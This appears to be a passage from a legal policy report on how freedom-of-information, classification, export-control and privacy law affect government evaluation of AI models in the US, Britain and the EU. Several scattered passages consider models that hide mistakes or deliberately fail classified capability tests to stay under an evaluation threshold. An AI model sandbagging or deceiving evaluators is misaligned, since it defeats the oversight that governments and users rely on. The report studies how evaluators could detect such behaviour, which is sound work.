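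### Test results and the hearing-aid case

Exemption 4's requirement that information be "obtained from a person" matters most for evaluators, because it separates information a company supplies from information the government finds out itself. In *Consumers Union v. Veterans Administration* (1969), a consumer group wanted the results of government tests on hearing aids. Manufacturers had supplied the devices, but government staff had tested them with government equipment. A trial court held that Exemption 4 did not cover the test data because the data did not come from the manufacturers.

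CAISI's finding that a model hid 30 mistakes closely resembles those test results, because in both cases a company supplied the product and officials measured what it did. Other rulings make the comparison less certain. In *Lion Raisins v. Department of Agriculture* (2004), the Ninth Circuit treated inspectors' observations of a company's raisins as information obtained from the company. In the 737 MAX case, the courts allowed the regulator to withhold its own comments where they would help readers work out Boeing's technical information. Officials therefore cannot assume that everything they write is open to the public, and have to consider how much of the company's information a reader could recover from it.

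That question helps the developer with the activation file. The evaluators chose the prompts, but the numbers come from inside the company's model, and a determined expert might use them to reconstruct some of the weights. If CAISI ran the model on its own machines, the facts would be closer to the hearing-aid case, so government custody of the model could weaken the developer's claim as well as increase the risk of theft. The developer could reply that the activations reveal a trade secret, which Exemption 4 covers regardless of who supplied the information.

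CAISI would need to redact the report. It could remove a description of the model's architecture or a quotation from the training data and release the finding itself. A developer might object that the finding would drive customers away. But in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that harmful commercial consequences do not by themselves make information commercial. Ten years earlier, a trial court had rejected a similar argument about damage to a company's reputation. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit also read "commercial" narrowly, holding that federal contractors' reports on the race and sex of their employees were not commercial information.

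### The foreseeable-harm test

Congress amended FOIA in 2016 so that an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Courts disagree about what this requirement adds to Exemption 4. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York required foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. In 2019, a trial court in California had made the requirement easier for agencies to meet, reasoning that disclosing private information necessarily destroys its privacy.

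The New York reading restores part of the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court rejected in *Argus Leader*, but it doesn't affect the strongest claims for withholding. CAISI could briefly explain how a rival would use the activation file, or how the data sample reveals where the developer finds good material, but it would struggle to explain how a rival could use the date of a meeting or the number of conversations in a test.

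The Washington appeals court has also insisted that judges consider foreseeable harm separately from whether an exemption applies. In *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2024), a journalist sought an outside monitor's report on HSBC's compliance with anti-money-laundering rules. The court sent the case back because the trial judge had found that an exemption applied but had not properly examined foreseeable harm. The case concerned the exemption for bank supervision, but the 2016 amendment also applies to Exemption 4.

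### Secrecy statutes, classification and drafts

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or specifically allows an agency to withhold. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the laws that courts have accepted. One is the CRADA provision, which would protect the activation file and the data sample if CAISI had obtained them under a CRADA. Others cover export licence applications and the functions of the National Security Agency (NSA). If the NSA had tested the model instead of CAISI, it could probably withhold the report by claiming that the report described its activities.

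CAISI has no secrecy statute of its own. The Federal Trade Commission has one that covers documents companies provide voluntarily to avoid a formal demand. Congress could give CAISI similar protection in the bill that would establish the center in law. Since 2009, a new secrecy statute must refer expressly to Exemption 3, so a general promise of confidentiality in the bill would not be enough. A good clause would cover weights, activations and training data from a developer, but not the evaluators' conclusions.

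Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Judges usually defer to officials on whether disclosure would harm national security, so classification could keep the entire report from the competitor. Exemption 5 protects internal advice and drafts. CAISI could use it to withhold an early version of the report in which two evaluators disagreed about what the activations meant. The exemption is less useful for withholding a final report, especially its factual findings, but an agency can avoid this limit by leaving the report in draft form.

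CAISI's access agreements may be easier to obtain than the material companies share under them. In *Detention Watch Network v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2016), a trial court in New York held that contract terms negotiated with the government were not "obtained from" the contractors. Under that reasoning, CAISI could redact the description of a developer's security system but not the clause on who may publish the results. A developer could cite a contrary ruling in which a court treated a royalty rate as the company's information even though an agency had helped negotiate it.

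### Notice to the company and suits to block release

Executive Order 12600, issued in 1987, generally requires a federal agency to notify a company when someone requests material the company has marked as confidential, and to give the company time to object. If the agency decides to release the material anyway, it must explain why and wait before doing so, which gives the company time to go to court.

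Suits by companies to stop an agency from releasing their information date from *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler, a government contractor, wanted to prevent the release of reports about its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. A company must therefore show that some other law forbids the release, usually 18 U.S.C. § 1905, which makes leaks of business secrets a crime.

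In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that section 1905 covers at least as much as Exemption 4. An agency therefore had to withhold anything within the exemption unless another law authorised its release. *Argus Leader* may have changed this by making the exemption broader than section 1905, and the Ninth Circuit left the question open in 2022. The data sample and the activation file probably fall under both the exemption and section 1905. Less sensitive information, such as the names of a developer's testing tools, might fall only under the exemption, in which case CAISI could choose to release it.

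A suit to block the report would be weak if CAISI had already redacted the developer's technical information, but it could still delay release for months, long enough for the developer to replace the model. A court can reduce what the developer gains from the delay by ordering CAISI to publish the undisputed parts immediately.

Developers have little reason to fear that FOIA will force an agency to hand their weights to a rival, but they have good reason to worry that an agency will release them by mistake. In *Myers v. Williams* (1993), an agency mistakenly released a secret chemical formula to a requester, and a court had to order the requester not to disclose it further. Such an order would do little good once the weights were online. Leaving the weights on the developer's servers removes this risk because the agency has no copy to release. The agreement could also let the evaluators keep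 the activation file and the data sample on those servers, and save only the results they need to support the report.

### *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*

The most prominent FOIA case about AI testing concerns the government's rules rather than the companies' files. On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested records from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House; the White House science office; the Treasury; and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the full text of the testing framework under Executive Order 14409, the legal authority for the framework, and the names of the companies involved. It also asked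 for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which agencies and AI companies coordinate how they find and fix software flaws.

Protect Democracy asked the four agencies to expedite its requests. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days, citing limited resources. By September 1, none of the agencies had produced any records, and Protect Democracy sued in the federal trial court in Washington. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that new models were already going through a review whose rules outsiders could not examine, and that a ruling months later would come too late to be useful.

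The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms agencies had given AI companies for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for both programmes. On October 30, ONCD replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records (60 pages) and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter, which Protect Democracy has published with an index of the withheld records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

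| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (business secrets) |

The index describes no record containing the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The government pointed only to the draft order for the legal authority behind both programmes, and it wrote that draft before the president had signed anything. The draft has the strongest claim to Exemption 5, because it records advice about a decision officials had not yet made.

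The claim over the framework itself is weaker. Exemption 5 generally does not protect a final policy that an agency has put into effect. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court also refused to treat documents an agency had exchanged with outside groups pursuing their own interests as internal. The White House went over the framework on August 4 with selected companies, which have their own interests.

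The national security claim also needs explaining, because Executive Order 14409 did not classify the framework. In August, an unnamed White House official implied that the framework was unclassified while defending the decision not to publish it. Officials may have classified it since then. General classification rules allow them to do so even after someone requests a document, if a senior official takes part in the decision. A judge could ask when that happened and whether releasing every page would harm national security. The government might still persuade a court to let it withhold details that reveal the classified threshold or the location of the models.

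For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects descriptions of cyber threats and defensive measures that companies share with the government. The act's absence from the Justice Department's July list of accepted statutes means only that the department knew of no court that had accepted it. The government could argue that giving trusted partners early access to a model is a defensive measure, since they can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. That argument is stronger for a technical plan than for a list of names, and it does not obviously cover rules on confidentiality or intellectual property.

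It is less clear whether the 28 messages can be withheld. ONCD says it derived the lists of partners from confidential customer lists, and a company's customer list is an ordinary kind of commercial information. In 2015, a trial court allowed the Department of Homeland Security to withhold the names of companies in a cybersecurity programme because disclosure could affect their business. The later ruling that commercial consequences are not enough weakens that precedent. A partner that has already announced its early access would also have little left to keep confidential.

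Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. If Protect Democracy wins, the public may learn what evaluators and developers have promised each other. The decision would not expose model weights, because none of the 30 records appears to contain them. If the government wins on broad grounds, CAISI could use the same reasoning to withhold its own procedures.

### Britain

The UK Freedom of Information Act covers recorded information that a public authority holds. Requests for the AI Security Institute's records go to its parent department. An authority also holds information that another person keeps on its behalf, but not information that it keeps only on behalf of someone else. A developer keeps its weights on its own behalf, so the department does not hold them merely because officials view them remotely. It would hold a copy that the institute stored for its own research,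 even if the contract said the developer still owned that copy.

Section 41, one of the four exemptions that matter most, covers information the authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. It would protect the data sample and probably the activation file. Like the American exemption, it does not normally cover the authority's own findings. In a 2006 case about Derry City Council's agreement with the airline Ryanair, the Information Tribunal held that neither party to a contract obtains it from the other. The institute's agreements with developers may therefore also fall outside section 41, except for technical details that a developer supplied.

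Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, including a developer's interest in selling its model. Unlike section 41, it can therefore apply to the evaluators' report. But officials must release the report unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. Evidence that a widely used model deceives people would be a strong reason for release.

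Section 24 allows the government to withhold information to safeguard national security, subject to the public interest. Section 23 exempts information that comes from, or relates to, the security and intelligence agencies, regardless of the public interest. It does not list the institute, but it does list GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which is involved in some of the institute's work. A joint report on hacking could therefore be exempt under section 23, while a report on AI deception written by the institute alone would not be.

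Two narrower exemptions may also apply. Section 22A covers research that the authority is still carrying out and intends to publish, if early release would harm the project or the people involved. It could delay access to the report in the example, but only while the institute still planned to publish. If CAISI sent British officials its findings in confidence, section 27 would let them withhold the findings, subject to a public interest test that takes the confidentiality into account.

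A British developer has less control over the process than an American one. Official guidance encourages authorities to consult companies, but the act gives companies no general right to be notified. A developer that learned of a planned release could sue for breach of confidence or seek judicial review. A requester who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, which can examine the disputed material.

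### The European Union

Requests to the AI Office fall under Regulation 1049/2001, which covers documents that an EU institution has drawn up or received and holds. EU citizens and residents can apply, including companies with a registered office in the EU. The Commission does not hold weights merely because an official views them on a developer's server, but the regulation would cover an activation file that the official saves, a data sample, and an evaluation report.

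The Commission must refuse access where disclosure would undermine public security or personal privacy. It must also protect commercial interests and the purpose of inspections and investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If it is unclear whether an exception applies, the Commission must consult the company that supplied the document. The company can challenge a decision to release in the EU's General Court and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

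EU courts have accepted a general presumption of secrecy for some investigation files. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to refuse access to a competition file without examining each document in it. The Commission will probably want the same treatment for investigations under the AI Act. Its argument would be strongest during an open investigation, since publishing the test questions could help the developer prepare its model to pass the test.

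*PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020) is a better guide to requests for a finished evaluation. A drug company tried to block the release of a clinical study report it had submitted to get a medicine approved. The Court of Justice held that the agency did not have to presume the report was secret, and that the company had not shown specifically how releasing the disputed passages would harm its interests. The agency could therefore release the report with limited redactions. An AI developer might reasonably object to publishing data that a rival could use to copy its model, but under this approach it would have to identify the passages concerned.

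Under the British and European public interest tests, an official can conclude that the public needs to see information even though its release would hurt a company. Exemption 4 in American law has no such test. An American evaluator therefore offers a developer's own submissions stronger protection from freedom-of-information requests than AISI or the AI Office does, except where section 41 applies in Britain.

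### How much secrecy evaluators need

Companies can make a good case for protecting what they submit. CAISI and AISI depend on voluntary access, and a developer that expects its data to reach a competitor will provide less of it. In *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court recognised that assurances of privacy can encourage companies to give the government information it needs. A legal briefing on Mondaq advises developers to check the protection for model weights and trade secrets before they share anything under Executive Order 14409. Security is another reason to keep some results private, because a report that explains exactly how to make a model write malware would help criminals.

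These reasons do not justify keeping the whole system secret. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, points out in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public cannot judge the quality of tests it cannot see, or find out which companies helped to shape the framework. Protect Democracy is also concerned about favouritism, because officials are helping to decide which customers get powerful models first, while AI companies and their customers may be donating to the president's political causes. Protect Democracy has not shown that donations influenced any decision, but outsiders cannot check without knowing the selection criteria and the customers' names.

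An evaluator can protect a developer's secrets without hiding its own conduct. It could publish its standard contract terms, the names of the models it has tested, and the general method of each test. It could also put the developer's technical information in a confidential annex to each report, so that a FOIA officer could release the main report without guessing which sentences might reveal a secret.

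## Security clearances, nationality rules and classified results

When officials classify a test of an AI model, they limit who can run it, which computers it can run on, and whether the company's own engineers can learn the result. Export rules can exclude foreign researchers even when nothing in the test is classified. Both restrictions especially hamper interpretability work, because few people can do it and many of them work outside the country where they were born.

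### Who can get a clearance

A clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets three American classification levels according to the harm a leak could be expected to do: confidential ("damage" to national security), secret ("serious damage") and top secret ("exceptionally grave damage"). Britain's levels are official, secret and top secret, and most government paperwork is classified as official. The EU institutions have four levels. Their staff can read the lowest, restricted, after a security briefing, but need a clearance for the other three.

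| | United States | Britain | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main checks | A background investigation, which goes deeper for top secret | Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC); Security Check (SC) for secret; Developed Vetting (DV) for top secret | The official's own member state does the vetting, and the institution then authorises access |
| Nationality | Citizens, with a narrow exception | No general citizenship rule, but some posts are only for British nationals | Normally EU citizens |
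| Residence | No fixed minimum for citizens, but investigators must be able to check the applicant's past | Usually three years for CTC, five for SC and ten for DV | Depends on the member state |
| Time | About eight months for a typical top secret case in early 2025 | Targets of 25 days for most SC cases and 95 for most DV cases | Depends on the member state; temporary authorisation is possible for up to six months |

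The American exception, set out in a 1995 executive order, lets an agency with a compelling reason give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to a specific project. The United States must be willing to release the material to that person's country, and it must be possible to investigate the past ten years of the person's life. This might let a Canadian interpretability researcher into one classified test, but almost certainly not a Chinese citizen.

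AISI is more flexible. In its job advertisements, it has required basic identity and criminal-record checks, strongly preferred people eligible for CTC, and asked for higher clearance only for certain posts. A foreign researcher can therefore do much of the institute's ordinary work, but not a secret project with GCHQ.

A security clearance usually takes too long to obtain during a test. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer gives the government at most 30 days of access to a model, while an American top secret investigation takes about eight months. An agency that may need an interpretability researcher for classified work therefore has to clear that person months before it knows which model it will test.

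A cleared person also needs a reason to see each particular file, a condition known as need-to-know. A CAISI biologist with top secret clearance has no right to read the results of a hacking test. The United States also requires cleared people to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

### Approved rooms and computers

Governments approve buildings and computers separately from people. American officials read the most sensitive intelligence in rooms built to block eavesdropping, and leave their phones outside. A company that wants to keep classified material on its own premises needs a facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and officials check whether foreigners own or control it. Britain and the EU institutions have similar approvals for contractors' sites.

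The computer rules are a particular burden for white-box work. If evaluators record the activations from 1,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, in a model with 80 layers and 8,000 values per layer, the recording takes up about 2.6 terabytes at two bytes a value. If the conversations are classified, the recording probably is too, since an expert may be able to reconstruct some of the text from it. The evaluators then have to store and analyse it on approved machines with approved software. Interpretability researchers often rely on free tools that are updated frequently, and each update may need a security review before it reaches a classified network.

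### What makes a test classified

A company's secrets are not automatically classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, an authorised official can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced, or controls it. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction or the weaknesses of systems that protect national security, and the official must expect a leak to cause identifiable damage. A model that a company built with its own money does not meet the first condition. Its weights could remain an unclassified trade secret even if the government held a copy on a classified network.

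A test is usually classified because of what the government contributes to it. For example, an NSA evaluator may write a question based on a hacking method the agency has seen a foreign army use. The question is then classified, and so is any transcript that repeats it. A result can also be classified in its own right, for instance if it shows that a model can break into a particular military network. If evaluators fine-tune a model on classified documents to see how much it can learn, the new weights may contain those documents and need the same protection.

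The order bars officials from classifying information to hide a breach of the law, spare an organisation embarrassment or restrain competition. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Under these rules, a finding that a model lies to its users about office work would be hard to classify. But if evaluators made the same finding while asking about military networks, they might classify the whole report because that is quicker than separating the sensitive paragraphs.

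Classification can stop an evaluation's findings from reaching the people who could fix the model. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a classified question, evaluators can tell an uncleared engineer that the model failed, but they cannot disclose the question or the answer. The engineer then has to guess which part of the safety training to change and cannot check whether the change worked. Intelligence agencies partly address this problem by writing less sensitive versions of reports for readers with a lower clearance or none. For a model evaluation, the writer must understand both the classified information and the model.

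### Nuclear testing and Restricted Data

Nuclear information is the main exception to the rule that private information stays unclassified. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "Restricted Data" means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. The definition applies regardless of who wrote the information and does not require an official to mark it first, so officials have long treated such information as secret from the moment it exists.

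The courts have hardly tested how far this applies to private work. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, even though its author had worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on it.

The same problem could arise inside an AI company. If an engineer without a clearance tests whether a model refuses to explain how to design part of a nuclear weapon, and the model answers, the engineer can't tell whether the answer is correct. If it is, the transcript may be Restricted Data on an unapproved computer. Companies therefore have a strong practical reason to leave these tests to the Department of Energy, which has its own clearances, called L and Q, and weapons scientists who can judge the answers.

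In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude in a top secret setting. They then got around the clearance barrier by having the agency write a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology had become dangerous, which was not too sensitive to share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to generate hundreds of artificial conversations and build a filter. In 2025 the company reported that the filter had caught about 95 per cent of the dangerous examples and flagged none of the harmless ones.

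This approach works for misuse because a filter only has to detect the outward signs of a dangerous request. Finding out why a model gave an answer is harder. If evaluators suspect that a model could answer a classified question correctly but is deliberately getting it wrong, they need a weapons scientist to recognise the right answer and an interpretability researcher to examine the activations. A researcher without clearance could still build a detector using harmless questions, whose correct answers anyone can see, and give it to cleared staff to run. The researcher would have to trust the staff to report honestly whether it still worked on the classified questions.

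### The TRAINS taskforce and the NSA's benchmark

CAISI gets much of its classified expertise from other agencies. In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce under CAISI's predecessor. Its first members included the defence, energy and homeland security departments, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST, evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST has not said which members need a clearance or whether CAISI's uncleared staff see the results of the classified tests.

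TRAINS is a sensible way to make up for a small standards agency's shortage of weapons knowledge. It is less useful for finding people who can detect deception inside a model, because agencies concerned with weapons, computer networks and disease chose its members. CAISI would have to recruit such people itself or borrow them from a national laboratory.

The NSA runs its classified hacking benchmark separately, under section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409. According to the Federal Register text, the NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, other defence officials. NIST's director is consulted on the design of the process but is not on that list. NIST's CAISI, the government's official contact point for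 AI companies, may therefore have no say in whether a model is covered.

Section 3(a) lets officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but gives nobody a right to them. A company might learn that its model is over the threshold but not where the threshold is. It could not then run the test during training or show that the agency had made a mistake. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which provides a published legal basis for the AI Office's powers to demand access. The paper's main objection is that nobody outside the American government can see the criteria.

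The NSA has good reasons to hide its benchmark questions. The questions might reveal which attacks the agency finds difficult to stop, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. The NSA has less reason to hide the threshold, because it could publish that and still keep the questions secret. The benchmark measures only how well a model performs during the test, so a model that deliberately did badly could stay under the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA checks for this.

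### Export controls on weights

Export controls are separate from classification. US Commerce Department regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad, depending on what they are, where they are going and who will use them. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Letting someone read the technology on a screen can be enough. Permanent residents and recognised refugees do not count as foreign persons, so a German citizen with a green card can be given access without the licence that might be needed for a German on a temporary visa. British and EU export laws have no general equivalent and mostly control transfers across borders.

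A deemed export needs a licence only if the technology would need one for that country. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule placed controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not on published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the government's position as a policy of not enforcing the rule. In practice, a company can therefore usually show its weights to a French evaluator without a licence, but it has to watch for a change of policy.

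### The order to Anthropic of June 12, 2026

At 5:21 pm on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. It could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, puts the time from the order to the worldwide suspension at ninety minutes.

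The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a transaction that would not otherwise require one. According to Just Security, officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. This one covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the department had treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the letter, using a model over the internet also counted as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that legislators thought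 it lacked that power. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual reason to worry about those services, but knows of no precedent for extending such a rule to every country.

A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order before any reported ruling, so the court may have nothing left to decide. In that case, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

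The broad definition of an export affected evaluators more than the dispute over weights did. A foreign interpretability researcher in Anthropic's own office needed a licence to send the model a question, and AISI's foreign staff in London needed one too. Yet Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Black-box testing, normally the least contentious kind, became as restricted as a transfer of the weights. On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

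Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as ending the licence requirement for both models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". In return, Anthropic promised to detect and deal with security risks, according to DW. ITPro reported that the company had also offered the government expanded early access, so a rule about foreigners resulted in more access for American officials.

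At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in Executive Order 14409, according to S&P Global (2026). Testing under that order is voluntary, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its foreign customers overnight may not feel free to refuse.

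Kessler also said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that such assessments were CAISI's job. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern, and that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Nobody has said the underlying assessment was classified, but Anthropic had to withdraw two products because of an evaluation it could not read. Other developers now have reason to wonder how the government might use what they show CAISI.

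### Sharing between national institutes

Three months later, the US government interrupted Britain's access without an export order. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. That is a reasonable concern for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, since every extra user could leak them. But it justifies a short delay better than a fixed rule that Americans go first, because British networks often run the same software and have the same flaws.

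Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days before the government restored access. They conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted, and suggest that it put more effort into work that doesn't require early access. An evaluator that normally gets less than a week or two with a model before its release could lose all of that time to a 17-day delay.

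Classification further limits who can see findings. American officials can mark a document as closed to all foreigners or as releasable to named countries. The United States has agreements with Britain and the EU on protecting each other's classified information, but these set conditions for sharing without requiring it. The country that created the information normally keeps control of it. If AISI gave CAISI a secret report on a model, CAISI would need British consent to pass it to the AI Office. Restricted Data is even harder to share. Britain can receive some of it under a 1958 nuclear defence agreement, but that agreement was written for weapons scientists and would not automatically cover an AI institute.

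National institutes can share their methods much more easily than their results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several countries' institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Two institutes could run the same unclassified test on the same model, each under its own agreement with the developer, and compare scores if those agreements allowed it. They can also practise on models with public weights, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Neither approach helps with a closed model that only one institute is allowed to access.

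### The case for clearance and its cost

The strongest practical argument for clearance is that insiders steal AI secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while working with Chinese technology firms. Background checks look for foreign ties, debts and false statements, and governments can keep monitoring people after clearing them. An evaluator who could copy a leading model's weights would be as valuable to a foreign spy as many of the people who already hold clearances.

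Clearance alone is not reliable protection. Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Air National Guard with a top secret clearance, posted hundreds of pages of American military secrets to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. When evaluators have white-box access on a company's servers, logs and limits on copying address most of the theft risk that clearance is meant to reduce, regardless of the evaluators' nationality. These controls do not work for secrets that a person can memorise, such as a nuclear design or an unknown flaw in a military network.

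A clearance rule would greatly reduce the pool of available experts. MacroPolo, an American research group that tracked AI talent, found that only about 37 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in the United States, while 38 per cent had done so in China. Many of those who studied elsewhere have since become American citizens, so these figures overstate how many people the rule would exclude. But citizens with close relatives in China can also wait longer for clearance or be refused it, and some researchers will not accept a long investigation of their private lives for a short project. These losses matter more in a field with few specialists.

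Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to correct. Outside scientists might notice that a benchmark measures memory of published attacks rather than the ability to invent new ones, but they cannot examine a classified benchmark. El-Mallawany cites an essay in which Jake Taylor, whom she describes as CAISI's founding director, argues that the government should provide public, standardised testing tools because trusted and independent standards matter more than the risk of disclosure. Taylor's argument is persuasive for most alignment tests, which can use invented companies and harmless secrets, but much less so for tests of weapons knowledge, because a good public answer key would itself be dangerous.

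An agency could require clearance only for the parts of an evaluation that need it. Cleared scientists would write and mark the questions about weapons, while a wider group studied deception using unclassified questions and published its methods. If the cleared team then found that a model had deliberately failed 30 of 200 classified questions, it could release that number and keep the questions secret. A foreign government might learn from the number that the model was more capable than it appeared, but so would the developer, AISI and every user of the model.

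## Privacy, copyright and criminal law on holding training data

A developer can usually give an evaluator access to its weights without asking any other private party, but it usually cannot do the same with its training data. Suppose it offers a government evaluator a drive with a million items from that data, including web pages, novels, articles licensed from a newspaper group, photographs, and users' conversations with the company's chatbot. The developer can waive its own claim to secrecy, but it cannot consent on behalf of the novelists or the users. If any of the photographs show child sexual abuse, nobody can consent to the evaluator possessing them.

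Weights sometimes raise similar problems, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the weights of an image generator did not store copies of the photographs used to train it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in 2024 that some models contain personal data because people could realistically extract it. These disputes concern fragments of text and images that a model retains, whereas a training dataset contains whole works and conversations.

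### European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if they have no office there. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, and the EU's institutions, including the AI Office, follow a parallel law, Regulation 2018/1725. All three laws require a legal basis for every use of personal data, even reading it on the developer's servers, and limit that use to what is necessary.

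A public body can usually rely on its official task as the legal basis for processing personal data. The AI Office gets that task from the AI Act's articles on information requests and evaluations. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 accepts the functions of a government department as a basis, so AISI can lawfully read personal data that a developer offers if AISI needs it for its work.

Information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life gets extra protection. An evaluator may use it if the person it describes has plainly made it public, as a politician does in a speech. That exception does not cover a post about a neighbour's illness, and a large crawl of the web contains many such posts. To use those posts, the evaluator would have to show a substantial public interest, based on a law with suitable safeguards. The AI Office could cite the AI Act, but a critic might reply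 that the article on evaluations is too general to justify reading people's medical details. The office's case would be much stronger if it searched for particular phrases and opened only the matching documents instead of copying the whole dataset.

The developer needs its own legal basis for disclosing the data. A valid order under the AI Act provides one, because the GDPR allows disclosures that EU law requires. Volunteering the data is legally riskier, because the developer normally has to weigh its reasons for sharing against the privacy of the people concerned, and a regulator may later disagree with its conclusion. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reduced this difference by letting a company skip the weighing if a public body asks for the data and states that it needs the data for its official task.

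Removing names helps, but how much depends on who receives the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case about Regulation 2018/1725, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A developer could give the AI Office coded conversations and keep the key that links the codes to names. But people often identify themselves in what they write, and a user who tells a chatbot about a lawsuit against a named employer is easy to find.

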